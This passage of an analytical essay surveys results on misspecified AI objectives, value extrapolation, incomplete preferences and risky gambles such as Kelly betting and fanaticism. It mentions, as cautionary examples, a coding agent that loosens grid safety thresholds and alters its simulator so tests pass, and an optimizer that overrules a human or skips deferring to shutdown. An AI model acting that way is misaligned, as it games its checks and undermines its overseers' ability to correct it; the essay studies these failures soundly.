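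In the simplest model, there are N states with true values between 0 and 1. The designers cannot make the objective exact, but they can guarantee that it gives the wrong value to at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if no state has a true value of 1 and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic objective can meet this guarantee if and only if β is at least 1/N, which allows one wrong value. In the proof, they give the worst state a score of 1 and leave every other score correct. The worst state then has the highest score, so all the probability ends up there. If β is below 1/N, only the true value function meets the guarantee.

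In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, one for each of two approaching trains. People want both trains to go straight. A turn causes delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State of the switches | True value | Agent's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

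Three of the four values are correct, but the agent still causes a crash. A Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four states start equally likely, the expected true value falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10, and less than 0.0001 at k = 100. With more switches, the required accuracy soon becomes unrealistic. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so β would have to be below about one in a million.

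Making errors rarer gives little protection against an optimizer of this kind. Suppose one state in a million is worthless but scores 1, and every other state scores at most 0.9. Starting from equal probabilities, a Boltzmann optimizer is more likely than not to choose the worthless state once k reaches about 138. If the error affects only one state in a trillion, doubling k to about 276 is enough. But these optimizers shift probability directly and do not have to find the bad state first. An agent that sampled states at random would need about 700,000 draws for an even chance of finding a one-in-a-million state. How much the theorem matters for a real system therefore depends on how the system searches.

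A catastrophic objective needs more errors when people regard many states as perfect. Suppose M states have a true value of 1, and the true value function takes at least three different values. A catastrophic objective then has to misvalue at least M + 1 states, because it must underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst one. If it scored even one perfect state correctly, that state would tie for the highest score, and some optimizers would choose it. With 1,000 states, of which 100 are perfect, a catastrophic objective needs at least 101 errors, so a guarantee that at most 10% of states are misvalued rules it out.

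This protection is weaker than it sounds, because an objective counts as catastrophic only if every optimizer does badly with it. A single error can still give the worst state the same score as the 100 perfect ones. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts with equal probabilities for all states would then end up in the worst state about one time in 101, and an optimizer that broke ties badly would end up there every time.

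This is consistent with the 2ε bound, because the objective at the junction overrates the crash by 1, the full length of the scale, so the bound allows any loss. β limits how many states the objective misvalues, but not by how much.

Cross and colleagues obtain a similar result when states vary continuously and tests allow a small tolerance. Suppose the designers ensure that, for a state drawn from their test distribution, the probability of an error larger than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic objective passes. To build it, one adds a spike to the true value function at its worst point, high enough to give that point the top score and thin enough for the tests to miss it almost every time. (The full construction also needs a second spike and a slight flattening of the extremes.)

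The paper stresses that this proves only that such objectives exist. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce that particular spike, and some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions. To estimate how likely a catastrophic objective is, we would need the probability of each objective that training might produce, which the model leaves out. But the boat-racing agent found a flaw that nobody had planted, so it is only partly reassuring that the spike is artificial.

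### The right attributes with the wrong weights

Neth points out that a proxy may include every attribute and still weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues also examine this case, assuming that true value and the proxy both rise with every attribute and that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. The agent then ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where raising one attribute means lowering another. Any point on the frontier is the unique optimum of some proxy of this kind, so the worst possible outcome is the point on the frontier with the lowest true value.

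In one example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A proxy can rise with both and still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

That requires a large error in the weights, though. In the example of happiness and beauty, optimizing the proxy 2x + y, which counts happiness double, leads to about (3.74, 2.74). This is worth 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. The proxy has to give happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty before beauty disappears entirely. More generally, if the attributes are bounded and every weight is nearly right, the score is nearly right for every state, so the 2ε bound applies. It is therefore much safer to get the weights slightly wrong than to leave an attribute out.

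### How much designers would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's values designers must put into an objective for it to be safe. They set the standard for safety using two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's values. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. V₀ is the expected true value of the best such policy. The second is an objective chosen without any knowledge of people's values and optimized by an agent that understands the world very well. That agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. V̄ is the expected true value of optimizing the best such objective, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value that results.

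Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Their first theorem states that a proxy r̂ can keep a fully capable agent at or above the threshold only if

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;d_{KL}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The terms are as follows:

- I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward function r* and the proxy. Designers have to supply at least this many bits about what they value.
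- p_att(o) is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about outcome o, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. If even that outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance, the fraction equals a million.
- Bern(p) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability p, and d_KL measures how different two such coins are. This factor grows as optimizing an uninformed objective gets worse. When V̄ + σ̄/2 is a very small number δ, it is approximately V† × log₂(1/δ).

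The two factors multiply because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If all outcomes are sorted into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in every group. The designers therefore have to supply a contingency plan with about a million entries, one for each group.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the code still passes. The designers could fix this once they noticed it, but could not list every such failure in advance. Each outcome is a whole history, so describing one might take terabytes, and a contingency plan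 might need millions or billions of these descriptions.

The size of that estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. With a billion entries in the plan, the bound is then 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. For the second factor to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The estimate therefore assumes that safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes about as much information as describing it in full.

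The theorem also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that what people value is independent of what is attainable. The second is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human values don't fit the second assumption, because someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar blackout an hour later would be bad too.

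The second theorem partly relaxes the assumption that rewards are independent. It divides outcomes into known cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards across cells. The attainability of whole cells then replaces the attainability of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, because in a deterministic world where similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a cell is no more attainable than any of its members. They acknowledge that this case is extreme. If a cell were as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt", the agent could probably reach it in many circumstances even when any particular history was out of reach, and the first factor might then be close to 1. The theorems therefore show that specifying an objective is very demanding if values generalize poorly, but they don't establish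 how well values actually generalize.

Their third result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts towards higher proxy scores under limited pressure λ. The agent then does better than V₀ for some proxy and some λ above zero, however few bits the designers can supply. The only other requirement is that some of those starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

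The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. At λ = 0, the rate at which true value rises with pressure is that multiple times the expected variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little pressure helps, even though the same proxy may be disastrous when a fully capable agent optimizes it. The theorem doesn't identify a safe λ or guarantee a large gain, and it doesn't hold for every proxy. At the railway junction, the agent's scores are negatively correlated with true values across the four equally likely states, so even slight pressure is harmful. The theorem still gives a reason to limit pressure, which quantilizers and penalties for departing from a default do in different ways.

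### Why "nearly perfect" is not enough

These results partly support the misspecification view, because the harm disappears when the error is exactly zero. But a smaller error doesn't always mean a smaller loss. It does if designers measure error by its largest size over all policies. If they measure it by how often the objective is wrong, the loss can jump from zero to the worst possible as soon as the error rate rises above zero. Tests usually measure how often the objective is wrong, which isn't enough to guarantee a small loss. So even if optimizing a perfect objective is harmless, we may have no reason to trust strong optimization of an objective that has passed every test.

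## Extreme outcomes and the limits of what our values settle

Tests can reveal an error in an objective only if there is a correct score to compare it with. For outcomes far outside human experience, there may not be one, which suggests an argument against strong optimization that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake:

1. What people value depends on their judgments about ordinary cases and on nothing else.
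2. Many consistent value functions fit those judgments equally well but disagree sharply about extreme cases.
3. Strong optimization takes the world out of the ordinary range.
4. So strong optimization leads to outcomes that people's values don't settle, and no objective could have scored them correctly.

### How correlated measures come apart

The second premise draws on a statistical fact. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, points out that even when two traits are closely related, the people most extreme in one are seldom the most extreme in the other. Height helps in basketball, but many thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player don't play in the NBA.

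Sometimes this happens because too much of a trait is a handicap, but Lewis shows that the pattern appears even without this. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and 500 people are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0. The two traits then add up to about 5.5 for the richest person in the smaller group and about 6.0 for the richest in the larger group. So the richest person is probably not among the smartest people, even though the smartest are richer on average.

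This effect is too weak to support the second premise. Suppose 1,000 options have normally distributed scores on two measures with a correlation of 0.9. The best score on either measure will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The option that scores best on the first measure has an expected score of about 2.9 on the second, so someone who cares only about the second measure can expect to lose a tenth of the possible gain over an average option. With a million options, the best score rises to about 4.9, but the expected loss is still a tenth. Lewis therefore advises people to keep betting on the option that looks best.

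### From correlated traits to moral theories

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) extends the idea to concepts. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotion, and African countries when surveys ask how meaningful life is. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't determine which of the measures the word refers to. Two people who learned it this way might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and still disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

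Alexander thinks moral theories are similar. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism implies filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality implies endless songs of praise. Alexander and one of his readers both note that the comparison with correlated traits breaks down here. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, but a universe of drugged rats is an abomination from a religious point of view, rather than the second-best outcome. Alexander prefers to compare moral theories to rail lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

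An example with invented numbers shows how much worse this is than a correlation of 0.9. Suppose value functions A and B both fit all of someone's ordinary judgments.

| Outcome | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a prisoner in chronic pain | 1 | 1 |
| An average life | 5 | 5 |
| Life as a millionaire with a loving family | 9 | 9 |
| A universe of drugged rats | 1,000 | −1,000 |
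| A universe of endless worship | −1,000 | 1,000 |

No number of comparisons among the first three outcomes can distinguish A from B. Averaging the two functions is a fragile compromise. With equal weights, both extreme universes score 0 and the millionaire's life wins with 9, but if A's weight rises to 50.5%, the rats score 10 and win. The figure of 1,000 is also arbitrary, because ordinary judgments don't determine how steeply each function rises outside the ordinary range.

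### How far the premises hold

Alexander says that the problem arises only for ethical subjectivists like himself, who think that morality has to do with people's conception of it. An ethical naturalist, who believes that moral facts are part of the world, can reject the first premise. On that view, one universe really is better, and an objective that ranks the other higher is misspecified. This preserves the misspecification view but doesn't help designers much, because most of their evidence is ordinary judgments.

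The first premise also leaves out people's judgments about extreme cases. Most people find both universes in the table repugnant. Alexander's explanation is that he intuitively wants to follow all the lines at once, so wherever he ends up, he has abandoned some of them. But repugnance is a judgment too, and if people firmly reject a universe of drugged rats, an objective that gives it 1,000 is wrong in the usual way. The argument is more convincing where people have no intuition. Many people have no view on whether a trillion copies of one contented mind are worth more than a million different minds, and it isn't obvious that they have a hidden one.

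As for the third premise, how far the world moves depends on what an agent can do as well as on how hard it optimizes. However strictly the river town maximizes, it will still get a wetland, a wall or a repaired bank. Alexander is thinking of a future in which people are nearly omnipotent. There, limiting optimization pressure helps only if ordinary options remain available and the agent favours them. If every option is strange, even an agent that picks at random will pick a strange one.

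### Armstrong's wide middle range

Perhaps it doesn't matter that values are unsettled, as long as the objective gives some weight to everything people care about. Armstrong defends this idea in *Very different very adequate outcomes*. Let $U_p$ measure how well an AI satisfies someone's preferences and $U_h$ how much pleasure she feels. The AI maximizes

$$U(q) = q\,U_p + (1-q)\,U_h$$

Armstrong claims that any q from 5% to 95% gives an acceptable result, although the results differ greatly. At 5%, the person is content, and the AI follows her preferences where they don't make her unhappy. At 95%, it follows every preference that doesn't cause her great misery. Few people would risk the survival of the universe to move q within this range. Values close to 0 or 1 are more dangerous. As q approaches 0, the person is happy but has no say in anything, which Armstrong considers a clear disaster.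 As q approaches 1, she might get everything she chooses but always be miserable, as in some forms of depression.

To see why the edges differ from the middle, suppose she has 100 preferences, each worth 1 unit of $U_p$. Satisfying 50 of them doesn't reduce her pleasure, another 49 reduce it by half a unit each, and the last one reduces it by 50 units. The AI satisfies a preference when q is greater than (1 − q) times the pleasure lost.

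| q | Preferences the AI has reason to satisfy | Pleasure lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 99 | 24.5 |
| 95% | 99 | 24.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 74.5 |

Any weight q above zero is enough to satisfy the 50 preferences that don't reduce pleasure, and the ruinous preference is satisfied only when q exceeds about 98%. Between about 33% and 98%, the exact weight makes no difference. But these results depend on the invented figures for lost pleasure. If satisfying each of the 100 preferences reduced pleasure by half a unit, a weight of 5% would satisfy none of them, so the middle range is wide only if most of what people want conflicts little with their pleasure.

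A commenter objected that an outcome Armstrong calls "adequate" might involve an enormous loss. Suppose $U_p$ is the correct utility function and lowering q from 100% to 5% halves its value, as in the table. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 100, a guaranteed 50 is as good as an even chance of the best future or extinction, and hardly anyone would call a 50% risk of extinction adequate.

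Armstrong replied that humans are underdefined systems with a bit of both functions in them, so no value of q is the true one. He added that people seem to mind losing something they value more than they welcome a gain. Their overall preferences are therefore closer to a weighted mix, or to a smoothed version of the minimum, than to any single function. A formal system under which an extreme weighting was correct would conflict with people's actual preferences, and Armstrong sees no reason to follow it.

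This answers the objection only if there is no correct function. If there is one, the commenter's arithmetic holds, and compromise may lose a great deal of value. Armstrong also concedes that he has no full theory of human preferences and that his boundaries of 5% and 95% are loose.

### Values that leave some options unranked

Someone whose values are unsettled may be unable to rank every pair of options, and so fail von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* gives the example of someone choosing between saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a slightly larger sum. She prefers the larger sum to the smaller but cannot rank either against saving the life. She isn't indifferent between saving the life and winning the smaller sum, because then she would have to prefer the larger sum to saving the life, and she doesn't.

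The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two standards for such choices. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is strictly better. In Gray's example, no option is optimal, but saving the life and taking the larger sum are both maximal. Sen (1997) observes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, which makes the weaker standard useful.

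An objective that gives every option a single number can't represent these preferences, since it has to rank the life against the money. Even if it agreed with every ranking the person makes, it would be misspecified because it would add one she doesn't make. But the added ranking may be harmless. If an objective agrees with all her strict preferences, the option with the highest score is always maximal, meaning that she doesn't strictly prefer any other option to it, because any option she strictly preferred would have scored higher. This holds even if the objective fills the gaps in her values arbitrarily.

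This reassurance is weak when the options are extreme. Suppose someone considers one outcome better than another only if it scores higher under both A and B. The millionaire's life, the drugged rats and the endless worship are then all maximal, because none of them scores lower than another under both functions. Incomplete preferences therefore keep us from concluding that an extreme outcome is best, but they don't rule such outcomes out.

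Options that can't be ranked against each other can also leave an agent worse off after a series of choices. An agent that holds the larger of two sums of money may swap it for the chance to save a life, since neither is better, and then swap that chance for the smaller sum. Both choices are permissible, but the agent ends up with something strictly worse than it started with. To avoid this, it has to remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse.

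In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that AI systems should nevertheless allow for incomplete preferences. They study a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences and must learn them from her choices. The robot has a new plan, and it can carry out the plan at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who can approve the plan or switch the robot off. If she chooses perfectly rationally, deferring is never worse for the robot than its other actions. If her choices are noisy and the robot is certain about her utilities, deferring is never optimal, because she might overrule a good plan by mistake.

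A rational human can look noisy if she has to rank options she finds incomparable. Suppose she judges options by two utilities, and x scores 10 and 0 while y scores 0 and 9. When forced to choose, she weighs the two utilities roughly equally, but the weights vary a little each time. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive implies that she picks x about 70% of the time and y about 30%. To the robot, this looks like error. If one option were better on both utilities, she would pick it every time.

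Developers commonly train language models on comparisons in which people must say which of two answers is better and cannot call them incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure flawed from the start. They propose accepting "incomparable" as an answer and having the robot learn several utilities. They prove that when the human is rational, deferring is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better.

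The result is weaker than the title suggests. Even with forced choices, a robot that is uncertain about the human's utilities may still find it best to defer, so incomplete preferences aren't strictly necessary for deference. Nor do they guarantee it. When the robot's plan and the status quo are incomparable, deferring isn't dominated, but neither is carrying out the plan. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action, but that is an extra rule, and Sen's standard alone would permit it to go ahead. Their stronger point is about evidence. Forced choices make a real gap in someone's values look like a mistake, and a confident optimizer may then feel free to overrule her. ("Feel" aside, the mathematics gives it no reason to ask.)

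### When no option is best

Even complete and correct values can fail to pick out a best option. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock posed in 1983 about a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Whatever day its owner picks to drink it, the next would be better. But if she always waits for a better day, she never drinks the wine, which is the worst outcome.

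The argument for maximizing a perfect objective assumed that one of the options has the highest expected utility. That assumption fails here, though nothing is wrong with her objective. Someone who compares whole plans won't choose to wait forever, since that plan is worth nothing, but she won't find a best plan either. She has to stop on some day, and her objective doesn't determine which.

How much this matters depends on how the wine improves. If its value on day n is 1 − 1/n, drinking it on day 100 gives 0.99, and waiting longer would add less than 0.01. If its value is n, there is no limit to how much more you could gain by waiting, whichever day you choose. Unbounded values also make gambles hard to evaluate, as in the St Petersburg game.

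Real wine owners face risks that give them a best day to drink the wine. Suppose the wine is worth n on day n, but each day there is a 1% chance that the bottle breaks. The expected value of planning to drink it on day n is n × 0.99^n, which is highest on days 99 and 100, at about 36.6. The puzzle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that maximizing a correct objective always works, but only when improvements never end and waiting has a negligible downside.

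Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, later argued that a similar difficulty is common in everyday planning. Suppose a robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivery to the first is worth 10 while delivery to the second is worth 9. Delivering it to the second office and then recharging the battery might be worth 14, which beats only delivering it to the first. But delivering it to the first office and then recharging would be worth 15. Adding an unrelated useful errand to the worse of two plans can usually reverse the comparison, so almost no plan of limited scope is optimal. Pollock concludes that optimality isn't well defined outside toy problems.

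A defender of maximizing can reply that the robot should compare plans for its whole future, which already include all the errands. If the robot's future is finite, there is again an optimal plan, but no real robot could search through so many plans. Pollock's case is mainly an objection to assuming that an agent can compare any number of plans without using time or computation, and it applies even if the robot's objective is flawless.

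### Does a perfect objective settle extreme cases by definition?

A defender of the misspecification view can reply to the argument about extremes that if strong optimization produces a strange, bad outcome, the objective scored that outcome too highly and so wasn't perfect.

The answer is valid, but it assumes that every outcome has a true value according to people's values. If some outcomes don't, an objective that scores them goes beyond what those values settle, while one that leaves them unscored gives a maximizer nothing to maximize when they are among its options. In that case, no perfect specification of human values exists. The misspecification view would still be true of a perfect objective, but nobody could construct one.

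The defender might adopt a weaker standard and call an objective perfect if it agrees with every judgment that people's values settle. If those values don't settle which of the two universes is better, A and B both meet this standard. An agent that maximizes A and an agent that maximizes B would then bring about opposite universes, each the worst possible outcome under the other agent's function. Nobody could show that either agent had made a mistake, but people would have little reason to welcome what either one did.

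Another possibility is that reflection would settle the extreme cases. People could extend their values gradually as their circumstances became stranger, and the objective could refer to what they would conclude. This might resolve many of the cases, since people already have firm opinions about some situations they have never faced. But one worry, from the discussion of Armstrong's example, is that several functions may generalize people's behaviour equally well to a much larger domain, and so have equally good claims. Alexander suspects that the problem may be impossible to solve, because any moral rule, followed far enough, departs from much of what people mean by morality.

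One of Alexander's readers concluded that we should stick to actions that several moral systems agree are good. A maximizer can do this if its objective scores each outcome by the lower of its values under A and B. The millionaire's life then gets 9 and both extreme universes get −1,000, so the maximizer stays within the ordinary range. In this form, the argument from extremes is a reason to avoid maximizing any single extension of our values, but not a reason to avoid maximizing altogether. However, if A was the true value function, the cautious agent has given up 991 of the 1,000 points available.

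## Risk: gambles over correctly valued outcomes

Valuing each outcome correctly doesn't settle whether to save a hundred people for certain or take an even chance of saving 201. One way to choose is to maximize expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Expected value can differ from expected utility, because an outcome's utility need not be proportional to how good it is. The difference matters because maximizing expected value can lead to almost certain ruin.

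### Double or nothing

Suppose a planner is responsible for one flourishing world. In each round she can accept or decline a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the number of worlds and a 49% chance of destroying them all. All worlds are equally valuable. Betting multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a planner who maximizes expected value bets. If she wins, she faces the same choice with more worlds at stake, and bets again.

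After 100 rounds, the expected number of worlds is 1.02^100, or about 7.2. The chance that any are left is 0.51^100, or about 6 in 10^30. The whole expectation comes from that one outcome, in which she has 2^100 worlds. She has probably lost everything by the end of the second round. If the game has no last round and she always bets, she will lose everything with probability 1, even though each bet looks like an improvement when she makes it. The owner of the EverBetter Wine has a similar problem.

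A common defence of maximizing expected value, that it pays off in the long run, holds for bets whose results add up. Someone who stakes $1 on each of a million separate bets at these odds expects to gain $20,000, and will almost certainly end up within a few thousand dollars of that. But the planner's bets multiply, so a single loss wipes out everything she has won.

In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much a gambler who reinvests winnings should stake. For a bet that pays even money, his rule, the Kelly criterion, is to stake a fraction of wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here that is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes the same fraction of current wealth on every bet.

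| Stake in each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.70 | 0.0000017 |
| 100% | 7.24 | 0 |

Kelly's rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which determines its long-run rate of growth. For a stake of f, the expected growth per round is

$$g(f) = 0.51\,\ln(1+f) + 0.49\,\ln(1-f)$$

This growth rate is highest at f = 0.02 and falls to about zero at 0.04. Above 0.04, the typical gambler gets poorer even though expected wealth keeps rising. Over enough rounds, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, but the median Kelly bettor needs about 9,900 rounds to reach the sevenfold gain that the reckless planner expects after 100.

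The Kelly bettor still maximizes an objective, the logarithm of wealth. That makes sense for money, since an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. Applied to worlds, it makes going from one world to two as big a gain as going from a million to two million. A planner who thinks all worlds are equally valuable doesn't believe that, so the Kelly criterion alone gives her no reason to stop.

### The St Petersburg gamble

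The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a related puzzle in 1713. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2^n$ dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected payment is

$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac18 \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

Someone who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any price to play once. But three players in four win $4 or less, and only one in 512 wins $1,024 or more.

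Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that people value the logarithm of money. On that view, the game is worth $4 to someone with no other wealth. But the casino can restore the puzzle by making the prizes large enough to be worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility. An upper limit on utility blocks every version of this kind, and so does a limit on what the casino can pay. With a limit of $2^{30}$ dollars, or just over a billion, the original game has an expected payment of only $31.

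If the gamble's expected value is infinite, the gamble is worth more than any prize it can pay. The player knows before the first toss that, whatever she wins, she would rather give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that similar problems arise without expected utility theory, for any theory on which a tiny chance of a large enough prize always beats a sure thing.

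### Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that the first of these is better than the second:

- V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing
- v for certain

In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, funding the research has the higher expected value. The same would be true if the bednets saved a billion people, or if the number of future lives were finite but large enough.

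Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few decisions for such long shots to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this may be a good reason to avoid them in one's own life, but points out that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If 10^31 planners each played 100 rounds of double or nothing independently, about 57 would still have any worlds left, but those 57 would together have about seven times as many worlds as all the planners started with. This defence needs an enormous number of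 independent gambles, however. For a chance of 1 in 10^100, no ordinary number of donors would be enough, although Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers.

### A devil's bargain

Wilkinson's positive case does not assume that people should maximize expected value. One of its arguments is close to a paradox from Beckstead and Thomas, in which a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. She accepts each swap because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which left her with a chance of about 2 in 10^22 of living another 10^50,000 years.

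Every swap looks good, but the whole series looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism: a tiny chance of a large enough prize beats any sure thing.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight decrease in its probability.
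- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight decrease in its probability. A finite number of slight decreases can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. By transitivity, the last gamble is then better than the first sure thing, so the theory is reckless. Someone who maximizes expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

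### What each side has to give up

Fanatics have to accept the devil's last ticket. According to Beckstead and Thomas, they must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. If someone is unsure which theory of value is right and maximizes expected utility across the theories, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too.

Those who reject fanaticism but keep transitivity have to reject a principle that Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs. On this principle, there is at least some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in the prize can always outweigh. Wilkinson concedes that rejecting it may seem a small sacrifice for avoiding fanaticism.

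Beckstead and Thomas try to strengthen the objection to timid theories with a raffle. At first, a ticket has a 0.1 probability of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. The first change makes the prize 10,000 lives in 99% of wins and 999 in the other 1%, which seems clearly better. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle saves 10^1003 lives with a probability of 0.099 and otherwise none. If each change is an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first. But a timid theory can imply that no number of lives at a probability of 0.099 is better than 1,000 lives at 0.1, so it must deny that at least one of the changes is an improvement.

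Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 100), which never reaches 1.

| | Sure thing | 5% chance | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 life: 0.0099 | 1,000 lives: 0.045 | 5% chance |
| A hundred times larger | 100 lives: 0.50 | 100,000 lives: 0.050 | Sure thing |

The two choices differ only in scale, but the ranking flips. Wilkinson thinks this is incoherent if every life has the same value. The alternative is to hold that, at some low probability, no prize is better than even the smallest sure gain. Then there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

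Ignoring very small probabilities has similar problems. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed doing so in a letter of 1714, and Monton defends a version of the idea. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is attractive, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignored all of them would give the chance no value. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but they show that this too is an extreme form of timidity.

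Another objection is that if value has an upper limit, the importance of saving lives today may depend on events nobody can affect, such as how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt. Those lives may already have brought the total close to the limit. Some bounded functions avoid this problem. With a utility of −e^(−ax), adding a fixed number of past lives multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Beckstead and Thomas describe a harder case, in which a distant galaxy is full of good lives in exactly the circumstances where one of our projects would succeed. A timid theory may then rank that project below a rival that would create a trillionth as many lives with a trillionth of the probability.

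Bottomley and Williamson replied to Wilkinson in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (*Ethics*, 2024). Their *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) defends attitudes to risk that vary with the stakes, and anyone who accepts such attitudes can reject Wilkinson's premise about scale. For example, I may sensibly bet one coin at odds I would refuse if all my savings were at stake. Wilkinson would answer that the comparison fails because money has diminishing value and lives don't. But it isn't obvious that people who value every life equally must treat a gamble with one life and a gamble with all of humanity alike. Of the premises an opponent of fanaticism might give up, this one seems the smallest loss.

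Giving it up doesn't remove the other difficulties. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Against anti‐fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy anti-fanatical intuitions in full generality without breaking one of three very plausible principles. One is acyclicity, which forbids preferences that run in a circle.

### Does utility already include the attitude to risk?

If the planner refuses to bet her only world, the orthodox response is that counting worlds was the wrong way to assign utilities:

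1. A rational person's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
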